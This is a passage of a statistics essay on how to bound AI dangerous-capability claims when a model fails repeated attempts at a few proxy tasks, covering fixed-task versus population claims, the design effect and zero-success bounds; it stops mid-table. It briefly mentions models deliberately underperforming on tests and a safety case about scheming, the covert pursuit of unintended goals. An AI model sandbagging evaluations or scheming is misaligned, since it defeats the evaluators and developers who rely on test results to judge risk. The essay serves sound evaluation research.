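# Inference about tested tasks and about a population of tasks: when the design effect applies to AI capability claims

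## Background: tasks, attempts and inability arguments

AI developers, and the outside evaluators who work with them, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new models for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. In a common design, the evaluator gives the model a few dozen problems, runs it many times on each, and counts the successes. When there are none, the developer would like to conclude that the model cannot do the harmful thing. How well the failures support that conclusion is partly a statistical question, because a thousand failures on a few dozen problems are different evidence from a thousand failures on a thousand different problems.

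### Why evaluators test for dangerous capabilities

The results affect whether a developer releases a model and what protections it adds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one when it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, so it relied on protections against that risk, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, contains the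 same two judgements.

Some of the evidence came from scored tasks. In one test, the model had to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens, and its designs met all five grading criteria for only one. Anthropic doubts that scores on this test are strong evidence of whether the designs would work in a laboratory. For the higher threshold, it cited weaknesses that are harder to count, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model in the series also falls short of the higher threshold, but asked for clarity on what kind of score would have triggered it. The same complaint applies to a count of failures unless somebody has written down what the failures are supposed to show.

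### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and many other industries have done so since. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the systems are unable to cause the catastrophe, control measures would stop them, they could cause it but behave well, or credible AI advisers vouch for them.

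The first kind is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because, even without safeguards, it cannot do what the harm requires. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, choosing this kind because they considered it the simplest and best understood. Google DeepMind has published one for an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of top humans and situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. The evidence for the second claim is the model's performance on proxy tasks.

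An inability argument is about threat-relevant tasks, meaning tasks whose completion by the model would contribute to the harm. Evaluators usually cannot test these tasks directly, because doing so could mean, for example, letting the model attack a working power grid. They instead use proxy tasks, which stand in for threat-relevant tasks and can be tested safely. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Clymer and colleagues want proxy tasks chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the harmful strategies either. If the proxy tasks meet this condition, a model's failure at them is evidence that it could not carry out those strategies.

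Failure on a task is weaker evidence than success would be. A single genuine success shows that the model can do the task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the model may also have refused, underperformed on purpose, had a bad scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions), or had an unlucky run. Evaluators handle most of these problems by changing the test. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of the model from which it had removed the safeguards that lead to refusals. Clymer and colleagues want developers to fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks (train it further on them) before drawing conclusions from its failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds a check similar to a positive control in laboratory science, in which evaluators run the same test on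 a model known to have the ability and see how often the test detects it. Repeating a test without changing it helps only against bad luck.

### Success probability, intraclass correlation and design effect

A task is one problem with a fixed statement, environment and scoring rule. An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task, which the evaluator scores as success or failure. Language models normally produce their output by random sampling, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The success probability of a task, written p, is the chance that one attempt at that task succeeds under the stated test setup. The definition includes the setup because, as Kaur points out, changing the scoring rule or the prompting method changes p even though the model stays the same.

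Tasks differ in p, often by a lot. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from these differences. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The variance of the outcomes then has two parts. One is the variance of p from task to task; call it B, for "between". The other is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which is the run-to-run variance within a task; call it W. Then

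ρ = B / (B + W).

The sum B + W always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average of p, so for a given average score only the split between B and W can vary. When μ = 1/2, B is zero and ρ = 0 if every task has p = 1/2, while W is zero and ρ = 1 if the model always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the other half. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in between, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, where B is 1/12, W is 1/6 and ρ is 1/3.

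The design effect turns ρ into a correction for repeated attempts. It is the true variance of a score divided by the variance the score would have if all attempts were independent with one common success probability. For n attempts at each task the usual formula is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. The design effect rises from 1 at ρ = 0, where every attempt counts in full, to n at ρ = 1, where all the attempts at a task together count as one observation. Even small correlations matter when n is large. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

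Measured correlations tend to be far above 0.1. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. Their estimates of ρ range from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4 for five runs per problem. A pooled interval is a binomial confidence interval that treats all attempts at all tasks as one independent sample. Because standard errors grow with the square root of the variance, the pooled interval here should be about half as wide as it needs to be for predicting scores on new problems of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues checked this by resampling problems and runs, and got an interval 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar result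 for language models that rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Why a tenth failure adds so little

In a simple example, half the tasks a model faces are hopeless, with p = 0, and the other half have p = 1/2. The evaluator cannot tell them apart by inspection. A first attempt at a task fails with probability 3/4, so the evaluator learns something from either outcome. After nine straight failures the task is almost certainly hopeless, because a task with p = 1/2 fails nine times in a row with probability only 1/512. A tenth attempt will then fail with probability 99.9%, and the evaluator will learn almost nothing from that failure about this task or about how many other tasks are hopeless. The evaluator would learn much more about that number by attempting a new task instead.

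The programming data come fairly close to a clean split between tasks a model always solves and tasks it never solves. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average across the 16 models, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. That figure is probably higher because they ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, which makes sampling less random than in much comparable work, and because their benchmark contained few problems of middling difficulty for these models. Extra attempts would provide more information if sampling were more random or if the benchmark had more tasks that a model solves about half the time.

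### Forty tasks, a thousand failures

Suppose an evaluator has 40 proxy tasks for some harm and runs a model 25 times on each, and all 1,000 attempts fail.

A model that fails every trial in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. They recommended a rule of thumb known as the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in N independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/N. In an AI test, the event is a success by the model.

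If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule p ≈ 3/N. Eypasch and colleagues advise using it for N above 30. For 520 prompts without a harmful output, Kaur gives an exact bound of 0.57%, and the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%.

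The 95% means that if the true probability p were above the bound, a run with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that claim would require assuming how likely each value of p was before the test.

For the 40 tasks, the upper bound depends on N. If each attempt is an observation, N is 1,000 and the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%. If the 25 attempts at a task amount to a single observation, N is 40 and the bound is 7.5%, 25 times as high. A bound of 0.3% would support a developer's inability argument much better than one of 7.5%. The evaluator can't use the design effect to determine N, because ρ can't be estimated from these results. With no successes on any task, the estimates of B and W are both zero, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero.

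Kaur describes a published result with a similar ambiguity. Anthropic tested an older model, Claude 2, on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. It reported that in four cases the model had given a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The four cases are prompts, so the result supports a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published. In the example of the 40 tasks, the evaluator has every outcome but must still decide whether the evidence is worth N = 1,000 observations or N = 40.

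## Stating which tasks the conclusion covers

Whether the 1,000 failures count as 1,000 observations or as 40 depends on which tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. A fixed-task claim covers only the tasks that the evaluator ran. A population claim covers a wider set of tasks and relies on treating the tested ones as a sample from that set. The first step is to write down which claim the evaluator will make and which tasks it covers, before computing an interval and preferably before running the model.

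One reason to state early which tasks the conclusion covers is that an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results knows that one choice gives an upper bound of 0.3% and the other 7.5%, and the developer would much rather publish 0.3%. The choice also affects how to design the test. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), advised asking "What will the results refer to?" before the plans for a study had gone too far, because the answer sometimes led to drastic changes. Here, an evaluator who wants a population claim would probably run fewer attempts per task so that the test could include more tasks.

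Government bodies now give evaluators similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything, and notes that a precise definition of the thing measured limits the claims they can make afterwards. One of its examples is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. No test contains all such questions, so an evaluator who adopts a definition like this has committed to a population claim, perhaps without noticing.

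### Would a repeat use the same tasks?

Evaluators can decide which kind of claim they are making by asking whether a repeat of the evaluation would need the same 40 tasks or could use 40 new ones of the same kind. If it would need the same tasks, the claim is a fixed-task claim, and results can differ between repeats only because of the model's random sampling. If new tasks would do, the claim is a population claim, and the uncertainty has to include variation from the choice of tasks.

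The two kinds of repeat can give very different results. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the tasks in a large collection and never solves the rest. An evaluator who draws 40 tasks at random has a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting none that the model can solve, and will then see 1,000 failures in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator reruns the same 40 tasks, the model will fail every attempt, however many times they are rerun. If the evaluator draws a new 40 each time, 87% of the repeats will include at least one task that the model solves. The evaluator would therefore be right to conclude that the model can't do the original 40 tasks, but wrong to conclude that it solves fewer than 0.3% of the tasks in the collection.

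*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) names the two kinds of luck. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the evaluator drawing one set of questions rather than another equally good set. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always repeat their answers. There is no prediction noise, so B is certainly better on those 100 questions. But on 100 new questions a model's score would typically change by about 5, so a lead of 2 is no reason to expect B to win again.

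Sometimes a repeat would keep one part of the test and replace another. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages. Suppose a repeat would use new problems in the same ten languages. Then the ten versions of a problem belong together as one draw. Miller analyses them this way, which on real data raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Anyone drawing a conclusion about languages in general would also have to treat the ten languages as a small sample of languages.

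The same goes for scaffolds and prompts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of AI agents would hold if the tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks changed, and argues that a benchmark's reliability can be defined only for a stated range of conditions and a particular test design. A task's success probability depends on the test setup, so both fixed-task and population claims hold only for the setup the evaluator used, unless the evaluator also varies the setup.

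### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalized this distinction in February 2026 in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). A fixed-task claim is about what the report calls benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, or standard set of test questions. A population claim is about generalized accuracy, which the report defines as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

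NIST's *New Report* announces a study that tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). In its comparison of 95% intervals for GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the selection of questions. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then be confident that one model does better on these questions but unsure which would do better on new ones.

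The comparison also shows that a formula can be valid for one claim but not the other. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gives an interval much wider than a valid one, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty, although running the same questions again would not change those differences. For generalized accuracy, the method is valid but gives the widest intervals of the three that NIST compares. Running each question several times and averaging the scores makes the intervals narrower. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, makes them narrower still but requires more assumptions.

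Miller recommends the simple method and notes that the evaluation software Inspect uses it for its built-in standard error. An evaluator who copies that number into a report is making a claim about a population of tasks, even if they didn't mean to. Fitting a mixed model can also imply such a claim, because the usual version treats question difficulties as random draws.

The choice matters more for some tests than for others. NIST describes two parts of BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", the models answered word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judged whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each fallacy question (a smaller W), but their performance varied more from one penguin question to the next (a larger B). If an evaluator ran every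 question many times, the interval for new questions would be wider than the interval for the fixed questions, and by a larger factor for the penguin questions than for the fallacy questions.

NIST leaves the choice between the two accuracies to the evaluator and asks only that the evaluator state it. Miller bases his whole analysis on the population claim. He assumes that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" larger population, because this lets a researcher study the underlying skill and not just the particular questions. Under that assumption, in his example with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, rerunning the questions can remove at most two thirds of the variance of the score. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Under a fixed-task claim, rerunning them often enough would remove nearly all of the variance.

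Neither approach says precisely what the larger population contains. Miller's is hypothetical, and NIST's consists of questions "similar" to the tested ones. This matters because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains, generalizing from a score to the ability the test was meant to measure is a larger step than generalizing to more questions drawn in the same way. The ability also has to show up with different wording, in other task formats and under real conditions. More questions and better estimators reduce the error only in the smaller step. If the 40 tasks in the example were capture-the-flag exercises, "tasks like these" might mean other exercises by the same designers, all exercises of similar difficulty, or the steps of a real attack on a power company. An interval that is valid for other exercises by the same designers may be badly wrong for the attack.

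### Deming's two kinds of study

Deming warned statisticians in 1975 against confusing these questions. He called a study enumerative if people would use it to decide what to do with the material studied. A buyer might test samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it, and a government might use a census to decide how many representatives each area gets. He called a study analytic if people would use it to decide what to do about the process that produced the material. Tests of wheat varieties or drugs are analytic because they matter for future harvests and patients.

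He told them apart by imagining an examination of everything in the frame, the list of units that somebody could pick out and examine. (He wanted textbooks to replace "population" with "frame", so he would have disliked the term "population claim".) Examining the whole frame removes the sampling error from an enumerative study. Testing the entire shipload, for example, would tell the buyer what the ore was worth, apart from any errors in the tests. An analytic study would remain inconclusive, since treating every patient in a group with a new drug would still not settle how later patients would respond.

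For a fixed-task claim, the frame is the 40 tasks. The evaluator ran all of them, so the choice of tasks adds no sampling error. Each task's success probability is still uncertain, because it is estimated from only 25 attempts.

A population claim can be either enumerative or analytic in Deming's sense. Suppose the evaluator had drawn the 40 tasks at random from a bank of 400. A claim about the whole bank would be a population claim, but the study would still be enumerative, because running all 400 tasks would remove the sampling error. The study becomes analytic when its conclusion extends to tasks that nobody has listed or even written yet. Deming thought the risk of a wrong decision was then impossible to calculate, because no statistical method could extrapolate beyond the conditions studied and only knowledge of the subject could support that step.

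He gave the example of a railway that carried iron ore pellets, where two years of tests had shown little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants could use this result because they knew the railway well enough to be confident that the next years would be similar. They could not have learned this from statistical theory. He was much less happy when an airline wrote to assure him that nine new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. After that, he resolved to make the subject expert name in advance the ranges of stress that a test would cover, and explain that the results would hold only within those ranges.

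The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a description of the kinds of task the conclusion covers, written by somebody who understands the harm. A statistician can't supply that description, but can compute an interval for the tasks it covers if the tested tasks are a fair sample of them.

### Why the correlation can't decide

Whether an evaluator should apply the design effect depends on which tasks the conclusion covers, not only on the intraclass correlation. A simpler rule would be to apply it whenever attempts at the same task have closely related outcomes, and leave it out otherwise. Economists have often reasoned this way about data that come in groups, such as people who live in the same state. They can compute an ordinary standard error or a clustered one, which allows for similarities within each group and so does the same job as the design effect. The usual advice is to use the clustered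 version when the two differ a lot.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the data and, in a study of a treatment, on how people were assigned to it. Correlation within groups is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify clustering. They give the example of a researcher who draws people at random from an entire country and averages their answers. People in the same state may give similar answers, and a clustered standard error may be much larger than the ordinary one. But the ordinary standard error is already correct because the researcher sampled individuals, not states, so clustering makes the interval too wide, possibly by a lot.

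They show the size of the problem by estimating how earnings differ between people with and without some college education, using a sample of 2,632,838 people from the 2000 US census. The ordinary standard error is 0.0012. Clustering by state raises it to 0.0269, about 23 times as much. The clustered figure would be suitable if the sample covered only a few states out of a great many, but it includes all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, so there are no unseen states to allow for. A method that corrects for this gives a standard error of 0.0035.

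The corrected figure is still about three times the ordinary one, because the rate of college attendance differs from state to state and Abadie and colleagues count that as another source of uncertainty about the effect of college. A simple capability test, in which the evaluator runs one model on every task and computes its score, has no equivalent source. The tasks correspond to the states and the attempts to the people, and only the sampling of tasks matters.

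According to Abadie and colleagues, researchers can't tell from the data whether the sampling of groups calls for an adjustment. Information about that "must come from outside the sample." The census data show how much the states differ from one another, but not whether the researcher picked these states from a longer list. An evaluator has the same difficulty with tasks. With no successes, ρ is impossible to estimate, but even an evaluator who knew ρ exactly would know only how much the tasks differ, and ρ is the same whether the conclusion is about the tested tasks or about others.

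The programming study by Zhou and colleagues, which had a median correlation of 0.74, for example, used the most recent public problems on the website LeetCode on the day of collection. The problems were therefore nearly a complete set for one period, not a random sample from a larger set. Zhou and colleagues report intervals for both the tested problems and a population of problems, and call the population interpretation an idealization. Both types of interval use the same outcomes and the same ρ.

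Some cases fall in between, where the evaluator has tested a large share of the tasks that the conclusion covers. Abadie and colleagues show that the right variance is then a weighted average. The variance that would be right if the researcher had observed every group gets a weight equal to the share of groups sampled, and the clustered variance gets the rest. The same weighting works for a model's average score over tasks. If the 40 tasks were drawn at random from a list of 60, and the conclusion is about that list, the first variance gets a weight of two thirds and the clustered variance gets one third.

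Failures are stronger evidence when the tasks come from a short list. If the model could always solve three of the 60 tasks (5%), a random 40 would miss all three only 3.3% of the time. In the very large collection described earlier, where the model could also solve 5% of the tasks, a random 40 missed every solvable task 13% of the time. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual standard error does not correct for drawing without replacement, which reduces the true spread of the scores. An evaluator can make this correction only if they know how long the list is.

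### Which claim to assume by default

A fixed-task claim assumes only that the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same, so the evaluator can defend it regardless of how they chose the tasks. A population claim also assumes that the tested tasks resemble a random sample of the wider set, and evaluators seldom choose tasks at random. If that assumption is false, the interval may be narrow and still miss the true value, and the outcomes may not reveal the error.

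Readers, however, usually take a score as a claim about a population of tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes generalizing from a benchmark score to expected performance on further data as arguably the standard form of inference in machine learning. NIST also observes that evaluators often want to treat their questions as representative of a larger set. Wang goes further and considers a claim about a specific set of questions appropriate only when the aim is to memorize that set, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, or when the questions matter in themselves, as with a famous open problem in mathematics. Otherwise, Wang argues, people care about the ability behind the score, and a paper that reports only the variation between runs omits a critical part of the noise.

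Wang's list is a little too short, because a developer checking whether an update has broken anything on an existing set of tests also has a good reason to make a fixed-task claim, as does anyone checking whether a published score is reproducible. But dangerous-capability tasks rarely matter in themselves. Deming criticized a textbook problem that compared how long 19 chutes from two batches took to burn, without saying whether the conclusion was about the batches or the processes that made them. He wrote that only a conclusion about the processes could be useful, since the tested chutes had burned up. Proxy tasks are similar, because a model harms nobody by retrieving a hidden piece of text from a practice system, and an evaluator runs the exercise to learn about something else.

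The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If readers take a fixed-task result for a population result, they will believe that the evaluator has ruled out success rates above 0.3%, when 40 tasks may rule out only rates above 7.5%. If the evaluator reports the population bound where a fixed-task bound would have been enough, readers will think the evidence is weaker than it is. Abadie and colleagues are right that this does harm too, and it could lead a developer to add protections that a model does not need. But when the decision is about a serious danger, this second mistake is usually less harmful.

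So a population claim is the better default for a capability test, provided that the evaluator can name the population. Before running the 40 tasks, the evaluator might write down both claims. The fixed-task claim is easy to write: "The conclusion is about these 40 tasks, with this scaffold and these scoring rules." The population claim has two blanks to fill in: "The conclusion is about all tasks of [kind], and these 40 were chosen from them by [method]." An evaluator who can't say where another 40 tasks would come from can't fill in the blanks, and should instead make the fixed-task claim and tell readers that it covers nothing else.

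## Calculating a bound for the tasks that were run

Under a fixed-task claim, the only relevant randomness is in the model's attempts. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score is p(1 − p). This is 1/4 for a task the model solves half the time and zero for a task it always or never solves.

### The variance with the tasks held fixed

Suppose there are K tasks with n attempts at each, and the score is the average of all Kn outcomes. If the attempts are independent once the tasks are fixed, their variances add up. The total number of successes then has a variance of n times the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and dividing by (Kn)² gives

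variance of the score = W / (Kn),

where W is, as before, the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The variance between tasks, B, does not appear. A repeat would use the same tasks, so the differences between them can't move the score.

The pooled interval uses μ(1 − μ)/(Kn), and μ(1 − μ) equals B + W. The design effect for a fixed-task claim is therefore

W / (B + W) = 1 − ρ.

This is exact when ρ describes the tested tasks and approximate when ρ is estimated from other tasks. Because 1 − ρ is at most 1, pooling overstates the uncertainty of a fixed-task claim, and the overstatement grows as the tasks differ more.

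Suppose the model in the running example had instead solved 10 of the 40 tasks 80% of the time and the other 30 never. Then μ is 20%, W is 0.04, B is 0.12 and ρ is 0.75. Over 1,000 attempts, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. The correct figure for these 40 tasks is half that, 0.63 points. The simple method based on the spread of the task scores gives about 5.6 points. NIST found that this method's intervals are much too wide for a fixed benchmark.

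An evaluator doesn't know each task's p and has to use its observed success rate instead. Plugging those rates into p(1 − p) gives an estimate of W that is, on average, too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, because each rate is fitted to its own attempts. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by n/(n − 1), which requires at least two attempts per task. They also simulated 99 tasks with five attempts each to see how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true average for those tasks. The corrected interval did so in 91.3% to 94.5% of the simulated datasets, and the pooled interval in 99.6% to 100%. The corrected interval did worst when nearly all tasks had a success probability near 0 or 1, because the estimate of W then depends on the few tasks with mixed results.

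Some benchmarks already publish this standard error. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve themselves at scientific research, computes it from the variance between runs of the same task, a method that also works for scores other than 0 and 1. One agent averaged 0.5053 at the start (standard error 0.0058) and 0.5090 after a round of self-improvement (standard error 0.0035). The gain of 0.0037 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.007, so it could easily be due to chance even on these tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 attempts per task, gives the formula for a single fixed task, √(p(1 − p)/20), and treats the variance between tasks separately. Its published intervals for average success resample whole tasks, so they apply to claims about a population of tasks.

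### Tasks as strata

Survey statisticians know this result from stratified sampling. A polling firm can call people at random from the whole country, or it can decide in advance how many people to call in each region. If the regions differ, the second method is more precise, because the sample can't end up with too many people from one region by chance.

A test with the same number of attempts at every task is a stratified sample, with the tasks as strata. The pooled formula would be right for a different test, in which the evaluator picked one of the 40 tasks at random before each of the 1,000 attempts. Some tasks would then get about 15 attempts and others about 35, and drawing easy tasks more often would raise the score. Giving every task exactly 25 attempts removes this chance variation, and therefore removes B. For a claim about a population of tasks, the 40 tasks are like the towns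 in a survey that visits only 40 towns, and the differences between them count in full toward the uncertainty.

### Repeated runs of an unchanged agent

In experiments from November 2026, Nguyen (2026, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*) ran a small coding agent, built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B model, on 128 tasks with four attempts at each, then repeated the runs with the unchanged agent in a separate session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, an overall success rate of 19.5%. At that rate, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. Using only the variation within tasks gives a standard error of 1.01 points. The square of this is 34% of the variance from the pooled formula, so 1 − ρ is 0.34 and ρ is about 0.66.

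Over the eight runs in the two sessions, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the remaining 35 contributed any observed variation between runs. The gap arises because the pooled formula counts the difference between the never-solved and always-solved tasks as uncertainty in the score, although that difference stayed the same from one session to the next.

A stronger model can split the tasks even more sharply into those it always solves and those it never solves. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and the other six never. All the variation between runs of the same task therefore comes from two failed attempts. Those counts give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the 50 tasks, compared with 2.1 from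 the pooled formula. The estimate of W depends on only those two tasks, however, so a sixth run of each task could change it a lot.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt fails, the estimate of W is zero and the interval has no width, which would wrongly imply that 1,000 failures prove the model incapable. The evaluator has to calculate the bound from the probability that all the attempts fail instead.

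A task with success probability p produces n failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Attempts at different tasks are independent too, so

chance of total failure = the product of (1 − p)^n over the K tasks.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means turns this into a bound on the average, μ. The geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. Applied to the K values of 1 − p, whose average is 1 − μ, it shows that their product is at most (1 − μ)^K. Raising both sides to the power n gives

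chance of total failure ≤ (1 − μ)^(Kn).

The right-hand side is the expression behind the rule of three, so setting it to 5% gives the same 0.30% as the pooled bound. If the true average success rate over the 40 tasks were higher than that, the model would fail all 1,000 attempts less than 5% of the time, however much the success rate varied from task to task.

The bound still holds when tasks differ in difficulty, because for a given average success rate, unequal tasks make the model less likely to fail every attempt. If all 40 tasks have p = 0.3%, the model fails every attempt with probability 5.0%. If one task has p = 12% and the others have p = 0, the average is still 0.3%, but the probability of failing every attempt falls to 4.1%.

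The bound can't be tightened below 0.30% unless the evaluator assumes something about the tasks. The 1,000 failures are compatible with 40 equally hard tasks, for which ρ is zero and the pooled calculation is exact, so the design effect of 1 − ρ doesn't justify a fixed-task bound below the pooled one. If some attempts had succeeded, the evaluator could estimate W and claim the narrower interval.

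The result carries over to tests with a few successes. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that the usual exact binomial upper bound holds for the average of unequal success probabilities at any confidence level of 75% or more, except when all attempts but one succeed. For example, a single success in 1,000 attempts gives a bound of about 0.47%. The exception doesn't come up in an inability argument, and even there the true coverage of a 95% bound can drop only to about 94.9%. Mattner and Tasto list several earlier papers that overlooked the exception, and trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Wassily Hoeffding in 1956.

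An evaluator who distrusts the binomial formula because tasks differ might instead use a general inequality for unequal trials, such as the well-known one Hoeffding published in 1963. For no successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives an upper bound of 3.9%, which is 13 times too high. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) mentions this inequality and derives the best possible bounds from Hoeffding's 1956 theorem. For few successes, these bounds are the same as the ordinary binomial ones.

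### What the average leaves open

An average below 0.30% doesn't mean that every task has a success probability below 0.30%. The model made only 25 attempts at any one task, and 25 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%.

When every attempt fails, the evaluator can compute this bound separately for 40 tasks without a multiple-testing correction. A correction may seem necessary because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one error is likely among 40 independent bounds. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 40 and would raise the bound for each task to 23.5%.

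We can see why by arranging the attempts in 25 rounds, each with one attempt at each of the 40 tasks. Let q be the chance that a round contains at least one success. None of the 25 rounds contained a success, so the 95% upper bound on q is 11.3%. This bound concerns only one number, so it needs no correction. The success probability of any task is at most q, because a round contains a success whenever that task is solved. So if q is below 11.3%, all 40 success probabilities are too.

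Reliability engineers use the same argument the other way round. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) considers a system that works only if both of its components work. One component has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. Multiplying separate Bonferroni-corrected lower limits for the two components gives a 90% lower limit of 0.417 for the system's reliability. The exact limit is 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681. The exponent comes from the component with fewer tests because, in the worst case, only that component can fail.

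The same thing happens when tasks get unequal numbers of attempts. If one slow task in the running example had received only five attempts, its bound would be 45%, and so would the bound on q. The bounds for the other 39 tasks would stay at 11.3%.

The shortcut no longer works once the model solves any task. The evaluator can't then use it to say that the tasks the model never solved are all below 11.3%, because the results determined which tasks those are. Suppose all 40 tasks have p = 12%. Each has a 4.1% chance of producing 25 failures, so there is an 81% chance that at least one task does, and the evaluator would wrongly place that task below 11.3%.

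The agent failed all eight runs on 83 of Nguyen's 128 tasks. For a single task, eight failures put an upper bound of 31% on the agent's success rate. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the bounds hold for all 128 tasks together, raises this to 62% for each unsolved task. Nguyen also notes, in discussing the word "never", that a task the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

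### Attempts that share a fault

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent once the task is fixed. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't violate this assumption, because fixing the task removes the correlation they cause. The assumption fails if attempts at a fixed task are still correlated, which can happen when a tool breaks for an afternoon, a server returns a stored answer instead of running the model again, or one badly worded prompt spoils every attempt.

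Even a very small correlation of this kind matters. If each pair of the 1,000 attempts had a leftover correlation of 0.001, the variance of the score would roughly double, because each attempt would be correlated with 999 others. With no successes, the evaluator would see no sign of the correlation, and the bounds would be wrong. The table gives the correct 95% bounds for 1,000 recorded failures under several faults.

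| What happened | Average over the 40 tasks | Any one task |
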